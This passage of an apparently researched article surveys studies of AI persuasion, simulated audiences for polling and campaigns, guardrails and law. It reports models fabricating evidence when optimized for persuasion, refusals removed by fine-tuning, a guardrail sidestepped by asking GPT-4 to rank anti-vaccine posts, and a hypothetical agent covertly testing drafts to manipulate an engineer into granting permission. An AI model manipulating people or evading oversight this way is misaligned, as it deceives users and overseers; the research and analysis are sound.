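Another way to use human data is to train the writing model to imitate messages that worked. This added only 0.26 points to the Llama models, which could be chance. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse. In the study, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues, written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had first trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. Further training on persuasive arguments raised the model's average effect on attitudes from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which trained the model to prefer arguments that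 had changed people's minds more, raised the effect only to 0.185.

Preference training may still be useful. The 95% interval for the last step runs from roughly −0.05 to +0.06, so that step could have added most of what the previous one did. Dalmiere and colleagues also took the preference pairs from the same dataset as the persuasive arguments, which left little new to learn. The GPT-4 result is another reason for caution. Its texts, written for each reader with a persuasive prompt, did no better than neutral text, although other researchers have repeatedly found GPT-4 models persuasive.

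### When the audience in training and testing is a model

Some researchers train one model to persuade another, without involving people. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) based this training on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) in which the sender can't lie but can choose what evidence to produce.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts at 50% or above. The prosecutor commissions a test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The test is positive 60% of the time (30% plus three sevenths of 70%), and half of the positive results are correct, so a positive result raises the judge's belief in guilt to 50%. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though nobody has lied and the judge knows how the test works.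 The judge's average belief is still 30% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%), and no sender can change the average belief of a judge who reasons this way.

Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. It earned a reward when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model moved toward its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". They then tested it on two other models as well. The table shows the average movement in scale points before and after training:

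| Model being persuaded | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | −0.01 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 → 1.45 | 1.34 → 1.67 |

The gains carried over to models that the sender had never practiced on, so the sender had learned more than the quirks of one listener. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Before any training, one message moved Mistral by 1.21 points and Llama not at all. A rational listener who allows for the sender's motives would be unlikely to shift that much on average.

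The experiment can't show which of these models reacts most like a person. Cheng and You asked 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the listener's changes of opinion were reasonable, but they did not try to persuade those people of anything.

Real listeners are not ideal reasoners either, and they differ from one another. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to include such differences by giving simulated listeners explicit rules for updating their beliefs. One rule, due to the economist David Grether, is

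$$\text{new odds} = (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta} \times (\text{old odds})^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. If the old odds of guilt are even and the evidence is four times as likely when the defendant is guilty, the new odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A listener with $\beta = 0.5$ underreacts to the evidence and ends up at 2 to 1, or 67%.

Training senders against a mixture of such listeners produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than training against Bayesian listeners alone, even when the senders had to persuade GPT-5-mini. These gains are relative, so a 40-point shift would become a shift of 41 to 45 points. They suggest that a varied audience is better to train on, but the listeners were again all models. There is stronger evidence connecting the rules to people. With parameters fitted to the verdicts of 446 historical court sessions in London,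 the rules helped the stronger models match real verdicts 4.7% to 9.1% better than personas did.

### Following a person's beliefs through a conversation

Most persuasion experiments measure beliefs only before and after the persuasion attempt. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) also measured them after every message in conversations between people and GPT-5. About half of the people included in this analysis hardly changed their beliefs. The others changed theirs a good deal early on and then partly returned to their original views, which a single measurement at the end would miss.

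Moore and colleagues built a simulator that keeps a record of what a simulated person believes. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, the record might include a related belief that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each incoming message into separate points and identifies which beliefs each point affects, how strongly, and whether the point relies on logic, emotion or authority. A fixed rule then raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, and a language model writes a reply that fits the updated record.

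An AI judge rated how human the resulting conversations seemed. The new simulator scored 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for two prompted simulators. But it was barely more accurate than the prompted simulators about people's beliefs. When Moore and colleagues compared the simulated beliefs with those of people who had started from similar positions, the average error on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.143 for the new simulator and 0.145 for the prompted ones.

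The more useful finding is that the prompted simulators can fail badly. Moore and colleagues wrote a "naive" persuader that only repeats, at every turn, that the claim is true or that it is false. It moved both prompted simulators more than GPT-5 did. One simulated person started at 0.03 on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5 left that figure almost unchanged, while the naive persuader raised it to 0.92.

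When the naive persuader, which repeats one sentence four times, was compared with five leading models, it ranked first on one prompted simulator, second on the other, and last on the new simulator. Moore and colleagues did not test it on people, so the last place isn't confirmed, but it's hard to believe that such repetition would beat the best models. A developer who optimized against either prompted simulator might end up with a writer that repeats itself. Moore and colleagues warn against optimizing against simulators unless they respond as people do.

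### Why did optimization produce falsehoods?

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines the cause most closely. The study used criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model acted as prosecutor and a larger one as juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and any evidence not on the list counted as a fabrication. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in the juror's probability of conviction over three rounds.

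With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor's average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points, close to the maximum of 90. Fabrications increased from about one per trial to more than six. Training also made the model more prone to fabricate in tasks it had not been trained on, which were selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

The simulated audience probably makes the fabrication worse. The juror determined the reward, and a juror that accepts invented witnesses gives the prosecutor no reason to stop inventing them. The trained prosecutor also started using lines like "I urge you to update your belief", which would be odd to say to a human jury but makes sense with a listener that reports a probability after every speech. The prosecutor fabricated evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror and in nearly 100% after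 training against the stubborn one.

Accuracy still fell when the scorer was trained on data from people. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, using such a reward model with the Llama models cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The effect was far milder than in the Old Bailey trials, but choosing among 12 replies is also a much weaker form of optimization than retraining the model that writes them.

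The objective is a better explanation, because it rewards a change in belief whatever the cause. Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 trials and measured how strongly each of 42 tactics was associated with conviction, controlling for the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresentation, pressure to believe and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but so were honest ones such as logical argument. A reward that treats both kinds alike lets the model use whichever it finds more easily.

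When the audience is real people, falsehood seems to be mostly a by-product of optimizing for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. A writer who knows eight true facts about a bus line but is rewarded for twelve has an incentive to make up the other four. In the most persuasive conversations, the models made 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained roughly six or seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one overall.

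Hackenburg and colleagues also told the large Llama model to use fabricated information. Persuasion did not increase (the estimate was −0.73 points, which could be chance). This is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But across all their conditions, they found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones.

El and Zou's results support the same conclusion. Qwen's training increased the share of posts with invented numbers by 3.1 percentage points. Even if every one of those extra posts had gone from a 50% chance of winning to 100%, they would account for only 1.6 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained.

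That makes the missing truth constraint the most practical thing to fix, because a campaign may lose little by adding one. El and Zou's prompts told the model to be truthful, so that instruction alone isn't enough. Models also mislead without any optimization. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found deception in about 26% of dialogue turns when eight models had ordinary goals, such as getting a buyer to view a house.

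Their remedy was to measure how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer thinks each is 50% likely. If the seller hints at a garage and the buyer's estimate rises to 80%, the belief has moved 30 points away from the truth. If the seller mentions the garden and the estimate rises to 100%, the belief has moved 50 points and is now correct. A reward for changing beliefs encourages both statements, but a penalty for false beliefs discourages only the hint about the garage. Training with a penalty for deception reduced it by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models, although the listener was again a language model.

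Penalizing falsehoods requires a way to detect them, and the model that wrote the message may be a poor detector. Wei and colleagues asked the models playing prosecutors whether the claims they had invented were true. Over training, the models became worse at recognizing their fabrications, especially in the middle of a trial, even though the fabrications became more obvious. Some of the fabrication was therefore closer to error than to lying. Improving the models' ability to spot fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

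The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a small amount of training on honest examples, and a penalty for misconduct. This combination gave the small models a balance of persuasiveness and honesty comparable to GPT-5.5's. The transport office has an easier task than the prosecutor, because it can list the true facts about its bus line in advance and reject any draft that goes beyond them before the simulator scores it.

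## Who uses simulated audiences now, and what limits misuse?

Companies now sell simulated audiences to businesses and political campaigns, and some of their claims go well beyond what published tests support. Researchers have proposed sensible rules for honest users, but dishonest users face far fewer obstacles, because the same simulator can rank both harmful and useful messages, and outsiders rarely learn of private simulations.

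### Market research

In March 2026 *Mother Jones* reported that Qualtrics, an established survey company, and newer firms such as Synthetic Users were offering simulated respondents. A soda company, for example, could use them to decide whether to advertise its regular or cherry cola. The co-founder of Synthetic Users told *Science* in 2023 that the firm's data was "infinitely richer" than the usual bland feedback. The data may be richer, but richness is not evidence of accuracy, because a language model can invent any amount of vivid detail.

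The polling company Ipsos showed campaign material to AI personas during the UK's 2024 general election. According to Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, local candidates' statements led four in five personas to prefer a candidate from a party they had not preferred before. Leaflets cannot sway real voters nearly that much, because some constituencies reliably elect the same party. Ipsos cautioned that personas cannot fully replicate human decisions and are probably most useful in early creative work.

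*It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) notes that businesses use synthetic audiences to test ideas they don't want leaked, and that governments might like to do the same before a budget. Accuracy tests don't measure this advantage. The "magic" in the title is a Princeton researcher's description of combining simulated answers with real ones, though the method's gains in practice have been modest.

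### Aaru and the Axios story

Aaru, a New York start-up valued at about a billion dollars, simulates populations to predict opinions and election results. In March 2026 the US news site Axios published a story on maternal health that cited an Aaru finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. Axios did not say at first that the respondents were simulated. It later added a note describing Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm", according to Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*.

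Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) presents an Aaru simulation from the same month, possibly the one that Axios cited. It reports 79.2% support for paid maternity leave and 75.7% for longer Medicaid coverage after birth, and it calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate". Public tests have not shown that simulated polls are precise to a tenth of a percentage point. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports an average error of about 12 points for Pew's digital twins. Pew tested its own simulator, not Aaru's, so Aaru might do better. To find out, a buyer would need to see Aaru's predictions compared with human answers that the company did not have when it made the predictions.

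The finding that Axios cited may well be true, since simulated samples often get the majority view right, but readers took it for a measurement. Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht, in an essay that The Straits Times reprinted as *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*, argue that polls are valuable only insofar as they summarize what actual people believe. They concede that ordinary polls also depend on modeling. In 2016 the journalist Nate Cohn gave five pollsters the same raw data and their results differed by up to 5 points, though they were at least adjusting answers that voters had given.

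Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, also worries that simulations could change real opinion (Karpas 2026, *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*). Politicians help decide what the public thinks about, so if they use a simulation to learn what "the public" wants and repeat it in speeches, people may move toward the simulated opinion. A later poll would then seem to confirm the simulation.

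Polls of real people also increasingly include answers from bots. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College told Mother Jones that at least 4% of responses in an experiment on a major survey platform came from bots. If half of the real respondents support a policy and every bot says yes, a 4% share of bot responses raises measured support to 52%, which could reverse the outcome of a close poll. Bot responses also contaminate the human data that researchers use to check simulators.

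Disclosure would have prevented the Axios mistake, and it takes almost no effort. The journal *Psychological Science* requires researchers to disclose any use of AI in their data and surveys.

### Campaigns and canvassers

Aaru says that its technology is "used to select candidates for office", which is a claim about sales and doesn't show that the technology is accurate. Prime Radiant, a British opinion research company, plans a more modest use. Its co-founder Jon Nash told Key that it was developing tools for an upcoming mayoral election in the UK. Canvassers could ask the tools which topics to bring up on each street. The simulated residents are based on socio-economic data, and the company can update the underlying model daily.

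Advising canvassers street by street is difficult for a simulator. The advice depends on how the residents of one street differ from those on the next, and simulators have been poor at predicting differences between groups. Daily updates would help only if the new data contained recent opinions. But canvassing is a fairly safe place to try this, because a canvasser who raises the wrong topic can tell right away from the resident's response.

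Some people who sell opinion research have doubts about simulation. Fintan Smith, co-founder of the polling start-up Convergent Opinion, told Key that it might be good enough for a routine market research tracker but could miss anything novel, such as party leaders running around Westminster in chicken costumes. James He, whose company Artificial Societies sells simulated audiences to businesses, has reservations about political use and thinks candidates should talk to real people. Nash said there was very little interest in synthetic data in government policy work because it lacks credibility. Key also cites a report in *The Spectator* that Morgan McSweeney, then the prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters.

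*Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, Allen Porter's advice for campaigns, appeared in the US trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* on November 3, 2026, the day of the midterm elections. Porter imagines a campaign manager who, the morning after a debate, asks a model what undecided voters think. The answer arrives in minutes and sounds reasonable, but no voter gave it. Porter considers this plausibility the main danger, because campaigns would ignore ridiculous answers.

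Porter also cites a comparison by Bisbee and colleagues in which 48% of the relationships estimated from simulated answers differed significantly from those in the human data. Nearly a third of these (roughly 15% of all the relationships) had the opposite direction. That result comes from an early ChatGPT model, and newer ones may do better. Porter's other argument, which applies to newer models too, is that opinions about a candidate can change in a week, while opinions about a household product may hold steady for six months.

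### Rules for parties and communications staff

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed rules. They cover when a political party may replace a focus group (a guided discussion among about six to ten people) with a simulated one. The answer depends on what the party wants from the group, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how closely the simulation is tied to data about real people.

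Novelli and colleagues rule out simulation, however low the risk, if the party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue together. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned characters and leave out minority views. In conversation with Karpas, Novelli stressed that models reproduce outliers badly, and that outliers can change what everyone else in a room thinks.

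Testing messages is a narrower task, and here the requirements rise with the stakes:

| What depends on the result | Examples | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | A rough shortlist of drafts | Prompted personas, or personas built from real data |
| Limited, reversible decisions | Scheduling, answers to common questions | Personas built from real data, with a correction from some human answers |
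| High-stakes decisions | Paid adverts, targeting | A simulation corrected with human answers, and a test on real people before release |

Under these rules, the transport office could use four invented personas to discard its weakest drafts, but not to choose the leaflet it sends to every household.

The general principle agrees with the evidence that a simulator was most useful for choosing what to test on people. The emphasis on voter data is harder to justify, because more detail about the audience mostly made predictions worse in the tests by Maiorano and by Li and Ji. A party could therefore satisfy the requirement for grounding and still have a simulator that ranks messages badly. It would be better to require a record of ranking similar messages correctly.

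Human focus groups are also a weak check on a simulated ranking of messages. Novelli and colleagues give an invented example in which a party tests three messages. Simulated swing voters respond best to message A, but three live groups respond most strongly to message B, and the party chooses B. Three groups contain at most about 30 people. If their support for a policy has a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, their average has a standard error of about 4.6 points, even before accounting for group members' influence on one another. The discussion might usefully reveal that a phrase sounds insincere, but it can't establish which message wins more votes. Novelli and colleagues also accept experiments as validation, and a randomized experiment is the better option for choosing between messages.

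Some of the other safeguards that Novelli and colleagues propose deal with politics inside the party. A faction could keep commissioning simulations until one supports its position, a practice they call "results shopping". This would be easy because the results depend so much on the prompt. They want parties to document each simulation, to have different teams commission and interpret it, and to let someone inside the party demand another simulation or a human test. For high-stakes uses, they also want an outside audit.

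Novelli and colleagues also worry that parties will lose skills. A simulation takes hours and a round of focus groups takes weeks, so strategists under pressure will keep choosing the simulation. After several elections, few people in the party may still be able to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm. Novelli and colleagues admit that a party with no tradition of focus groups has less to lose and might even gain.

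Wihbey and D'Alonzo reach a similar position in *AI Simulations of Audience Attitudes and Policy Preferences*, a research review for communications and media staff. They consider language models useful for preliminary work such as refining a survey, but generally not a reliable substitute for human respondents, especially on policy. They recommend using AI to improve a study's design, collecting the data from people, being open about the method, and checking AI results against human ones. This standard is stricter than the evidence requires for discarding weak headline drafts, where a mistake does little harm, but about right for any number an organization intends to publish.

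### Uses that no party should allow

Everything so far assumes a user who wants accurate answers for a legitimate purpose. Novelli and colleagues also list three uses they would forbid even if the simulation worked well: simulating another party's voters to design attacks, tuning messages to keep targeted groups from voting, and using simulated focus groups to improve disinformation.

The last two uses would also be wrong with a human focus group. The first is more debatable, because parties have always tested attacks with their opponents' supporters, and accurate attacks on a rival's record are a normal part of elections. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that stating these prohibitions does not enforce them, but hope that naming the uses will give people a standard to hold parties to.

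### The vaccine-post test

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether a simulator could help someone spread harmful messages. In their 2024 working paper, GPT-4 refused to write anti-vaccine messages. But when they gave it existing social media posts, it predicted how much each post would reduce people's intentions to get vaccinated, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with the measured effects. The five posts it rated most harmful lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points.

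A correlation of 0.49 is close to GPT-4's 0.47 on survey megastudies, so the model was about as good at ranking harmful posts as at ranking other messages on a common theme. Assuming normal distributions, as earlier, it would put about 66% of random pairs in the right order. Someone who used it to pick from a large pool would get about half the extra effect that perfect knowledge would give.

These figures don't show how much the model adds to what a propagandist could already do. An experienced person who read the same posts might pick five that are just as harmful, and across the megastudies GPT-4 was only about as accurate as pooled expert forecasts. The model's real advantage is that it can score 50,000 posts in an afternoon, compared with the 50 a person can read.

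The version published in *Nature* in July 2026 kept the test, as Bickley confirms. That version also includes a survey of 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw. Ashokkumar and colleagues used their collection of experiments to examine several of these uses, including pilot testing, choosing between interventions and identifying findings that need replication. They also examined the risks of bias and misuse. In the *Nature* version, predictions from prominent open-weight models also correlated strongly with the results of experiments, which bears on misuse because anyone can download these models.

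### Would a second-order guardrail work?

Ordinary guardrails stop a model from writing harmful content. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues propose a "second-order" guardrail that would also stop it from simulating experiments on such content. GPT-4, for example, would refuse to predict which anti-vaccine post works best, just as it refuses to write one. Bickley likewise argues that blocking obviously harmful prompts is not enough, and that systems may need protection against people using them to rank, optimize or target harmful persuasion.

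The proposal addresses a real gap, but many people have good reasons to ask for the same ranking of messages that a propagandist wants. A moderator with 10,000 reported posts and time to review 100 needs to know which ones do the most damage, and a health department needs to know which rumor to answer first.

Even an accurate filter would block many legitimate users. Suppose 1,000 people ask for such a ranking, and 10 of them mean harm. A filter that stops 90% of the harmful users and wrongly stops 5% of the others would block 9 propagandists and about 50 moderators and researchers. These numbers are invented, but legitimate users could easily be the large majority. Developers could block fewer of them by giving verified organizations access, if they were willing to do the checking.

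A ranking of acceptable messages can also reveal harmful ones. If a health department asks for a ranking of 200 real posts about vaccines by how much they would increase vaccination, the posts at the bottom are those predicted to reduce it most. A developer could hide the bottom of the list, but the department may need it to learn which of its own drafts backfire.

Silicon sampling makes misuse even harder to detect, because each request may contain only one persona, one message and one question. Nothing in a single request shows that anyone is comparing messages, so a developer would have to look for patterns across an account.

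Open-weight models are the biggest obstacle to limiting misuse. A developer can refuse requests on its own servers but cannot control a model that someone runs on their own computer, and users can remove refusals with further training, as Dalmiere and colleagues did for their research. Since open-weight models also predict experimental results well, a second-order guardrail on commercial models would mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to use open-weight ones. It would not stop a government or a well-funded campaign, but it would still be useful because casual misuse is probably more common than organized misuse.

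### What usage policies and the law reach

Some developers already restrict political uses of their models. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic's September 2025 policies prohibit voter and campaign targeting, as well as uses that deceive voters or disrupt democratic processes. Read literally, OpenAI's rule seems to prohibit a party from privately testing its leaflets on simulated voters, even if every leaflet is true.

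Developers' conditions on how campaigns use their models are hard to enforce. A campaign's question about how a 45-year-old commuter would react to a paragraph on bus fares looks like ordinary market research. The campaign may also have bought the simulation from another company, in which case the developer sees only that company's account. Developers of open-weight models can put similar conditions in a license, but they can't see whether users follow them.

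Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

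A private simulation probably falls outside this ban because the simulator sends nothing to anyone. If a campaign worker uses it to choose a misleading leaflet and then posts the leaflet by hand, the AI system itself has not used a technique on a voter. A chatbot that ranked possible replies and sent the most manipulative one would be much closer to what the ban describes. Courts have not yet settled which uses between these two cases are banned.

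The Act also treats AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behavior as high-risk, which will bring duties such as risk management and human oversight once those provisions apply. It exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools that organize or optimize a campaign from an administrative or logistical point of view. A regulator could argue that a message simulator is exempt because voters never see its scores, or that it is not exempt because choosing what to tell voters goes beyond administration and logistics.

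Data protection law covers more private work, because it applies to how an organization handles personal data whether or not it publishes anything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives political opinions special protection, so a party that builds digital twins of named voters would usually need their explicit consent or another specific legal ground. Novelli and colleagues recommend getting explicit consent where the law requires it, collecting as little data as possible, and removing or disguising identities. But these rules hardly apply to a simulator that uses invented personas or one generic reader.

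## Could an AI system use a simulator of people as an internal oracle?

So far, people such as campaigners and researchers have run the simulators and used the predictions to decide what to send. But a language model can both write messages and predict reactions to them, so an AI system could write several messages, compare the predicted reactions and choose one before it replies. A simulator that an AI system consults this way, within its own reasoning, is an internal oracle. The worry is that this could make AI systems far more persuasive than people without anyone seeing how.

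Suppose a company's AI agent needs a permission that only one engineer can grant. The agent drafts 1,000 requests, predicts the engineer's reaction to each, and sends the one it predicts is most likely to get approval. The engineer sees one polite message and never learns that the agent tested 999 others.

For this to be a serious danger, six things have to be true:

1. The system has knowledge of how people react to messages.
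2. It can apply that knowledge to its own drafts without outside help.
3. It can search through many drafts cheaply.
4. Its predictions hold for real people.
5. The gain in persuasion is large enough to bring power, such as votes, money or freedom from human control.
6. The rehearsal leaves little for others to notice.

All six are about ability. The system also needs a reason to use a simulator, but the reason doesn't have to be a goal of its own, since a user can ask for the most persuasive reply.

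### Where the worry comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that might help an AI system take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI system could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization.

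The summary includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant's relation to a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants have far bigger brains but mice live largely unaffected by them.

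In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that much weaker systems could do damage. He expected slow progress, improving defenses and a real but not massive decline in society's ability to reason. The tools he imagined include a coach that reads a conversation and everything known about the other person, then suggests what to say next. With another, which would work only on AI targets, an attacker steals a copy of the target and tries inputs on it until one succeeds. An internal oracle would try something similar on a person, but with a prediction of the person instead of an exact copy, so its success would depend heavily on the quality of that prediction.

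Persuasion also looks easier to train than many other dangerous skills, because a conversation gives feedback within minutes, while a plan that takes months gives one result at the end. Developers might train persuasion by accident, since rewarding a chatbot for replies that users like can also reward it for telling them what they want to hear.

### Knowledge that a model's answers miss

A model's answers can understate what it has learned, so the survey results may not mean that models know too little about people for any of this to work. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang recovered much better predictions from models' internal states than from their answers in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

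They gave a model a demographic group and a survey question, then recorded its activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the model computes on the way to an answer. From these numbers, a simple statistical model called a probe predicted how the group had really answered. If $x$ is the list of activations at one layer, the predicted share for answer $k$ is

$$\hat\pi_k = \frac{e^{\theta_k \cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j \cdot x}}$$

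where $\theta_k$ is a list of weights for that answer. Training adjusts only these weights and leaves the language model unchanged.

Across 22 groups, the probes matched the human answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did. The probes were competitive with fine-tuning and used nearly 300 times less computation. Knowledge of the groups' answers appeared in the models' middle layers, and most of the loss of that knowledge happened at the last step, where the model turns its activations into probabilities for words. Jahanparast and colleagues could also move the model's answers toward or away from a group's by altering the internal features linked to that group.

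*Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach to election forecasting on seven models and six national elections. The approach sometimes beat forecasts based on the models' outputs.

This is good evidence that models hold more information about opinions than their outputs show, but it leaves two gaps in the internal-oracle argument. The researchers trained their probes on real survey answers, which a model drafting a message doesn't have, so the probes may read information that the model can't use itself. Predicting what a group thinks is also different from predicting which message would change its mind. Li and Ji found with their climate interventions that a simulator can be good at the first and bad at the second.

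### Can a model use the knowledge unaided?

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined the gap between the information a model holds and the information it uses. The study covered 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, mostly with Mistral-7B, a small open model. It compared the distances between groups inside the model with the distances between their real survey answers. The correlation was as high as 0.63 in the best parts of the model, so the model represented the differences between groups fairly faithfully.

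The model hardly used this map. Replacing a person's entire identity in the prompt changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of the prediction error, and did not reliably bring them closer to the new group's real answers. A probe on a single component of the model was 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers were. But its predictions barely distinguished which groups were more favorable on any particular question, which is the information needed to tailor a message.

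These results are consistent with those of Jahanparast and colleagues, who changed a model's answers by setting internal features to new values. A model's answers can change when a researcher alters a feature, even if the model normally makes little use of it. Larger models may use more of the information they encode.

A much simpler way to get at the knowledge is to ask the model for it. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the answers models gave when playing a member of a group with the percentages they stated for that group. On questions from the World Values Survey, the most likely answer differed between the two methods 37% of the time, averaged over three models. The stated percentages were closer to the human results, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80 for role-play, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A system comparing drafts would therefore probably do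 better to predict its audience's reaction than to role-play it, and it could write that prediction in its own reasoning.

Some of this advantage is less useful than it sounds. Both methods predicted the most common answer about equally well, so the stated percentages did better mainly because they were more spread out. A spread-out guess will match any divided population fairly well. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched the percentages stated by a model called OLMo. Mongolia came second, although OLMo had seen almost no Mongolian text and the prompt had not mentioned any country, because Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options.

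*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that as few as 1 to 10 real examples can calibrate a model's predicted distributions, though success varied between groups. An AI agent with access to a few of its audience's earlier replies might therefore have enough data to calibrate its simulator.

Models already adapt to their readers without being told to. The clearest sign comes from *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025), which found that chatbots infer users' demographics from hints in the conversation, and that these inferences affect the careers and activities they recommend. Commercial models did this even though they refused to reason openly from a user's demographics. Adapting one reply to the reader, however, is very different from drafting hundreds and predicting the response to each.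 Anyone can instruct a model to do that, but none of these experiments shows a model doing it spontaneously.

### Private predictions or real feedback

The search is cheap. At the prices Lam and colleagues paid, 1,000 simulated interviews would cost $5 to $10, and a system could write 1,000 short drafts for about the same.

Making an internal oracle accurate is the harder part, because one built from a prompted model would share the weaknesses such models showed in predicting how people respond to headlines and arguments. For example, they tend to overestimate how well AI-written messages work.

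Other AI methods learn from what people really do. A recommender system, which chooses posts or videos for each user, learns from records of earlier choices. A live A/B test learns from responses to the very messages it compares. Both have limits that a language model doesn't:

| Method | What it learns from | Can it write a new message? | Do people see the rejected messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender system | Logged behavior of many users | No | Often, while it learns |
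| Live A/B test | Responses to the messages being compared | No | Yes |
| Prompted language model | Mostly text | Yes | No |
| Language model trained on responses | Text and records of past responses | Yes | No |

When real feedback is plentiful, it usually identifies better messages than a simulator does. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for messages' true effects and 25 points for people's answers. A platform that tests 100 messages on 10,000 people each can expect to find one about 2.4 points better than average. By the selection formula, using an oracle whose predictions correlate at 0.4 with the true effects to pick the best of 10,000 drafts would gain only about 1.5 points. But the platform has to show its messages to a million people, most of whom see one that it later rejects.

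A company with millions of users thus has little reason to rely on an internal oracle alone. The oracle is more useful to a sender with a small audience, only one chance to send its message, or a reason to hide what it is trying, but such a sender can't check the oracle's predictions.

A chatbot with many users can combine the two approaches, since it collects real reactions to its own messages. The reward model that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained in 2025 is an early example.

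### AI against expert persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no statistically significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The overall difference was 0.02 in the models' favor, measured with Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

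The results varied a lot between studies, and chance did not explain about 76% of the variation. The model, format and topic together accounted for most of the variation, but fitting several factors to only 12 data points can easily exaggerate their importance. The literature search ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single message rather than a conversation.

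Newer models in conversation do far better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants discussed a UK policy by text with an AI system or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters among them also helped choose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid research.

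| Persuader | Average change in agreement, compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Coaching let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments in their past conversations, but they improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

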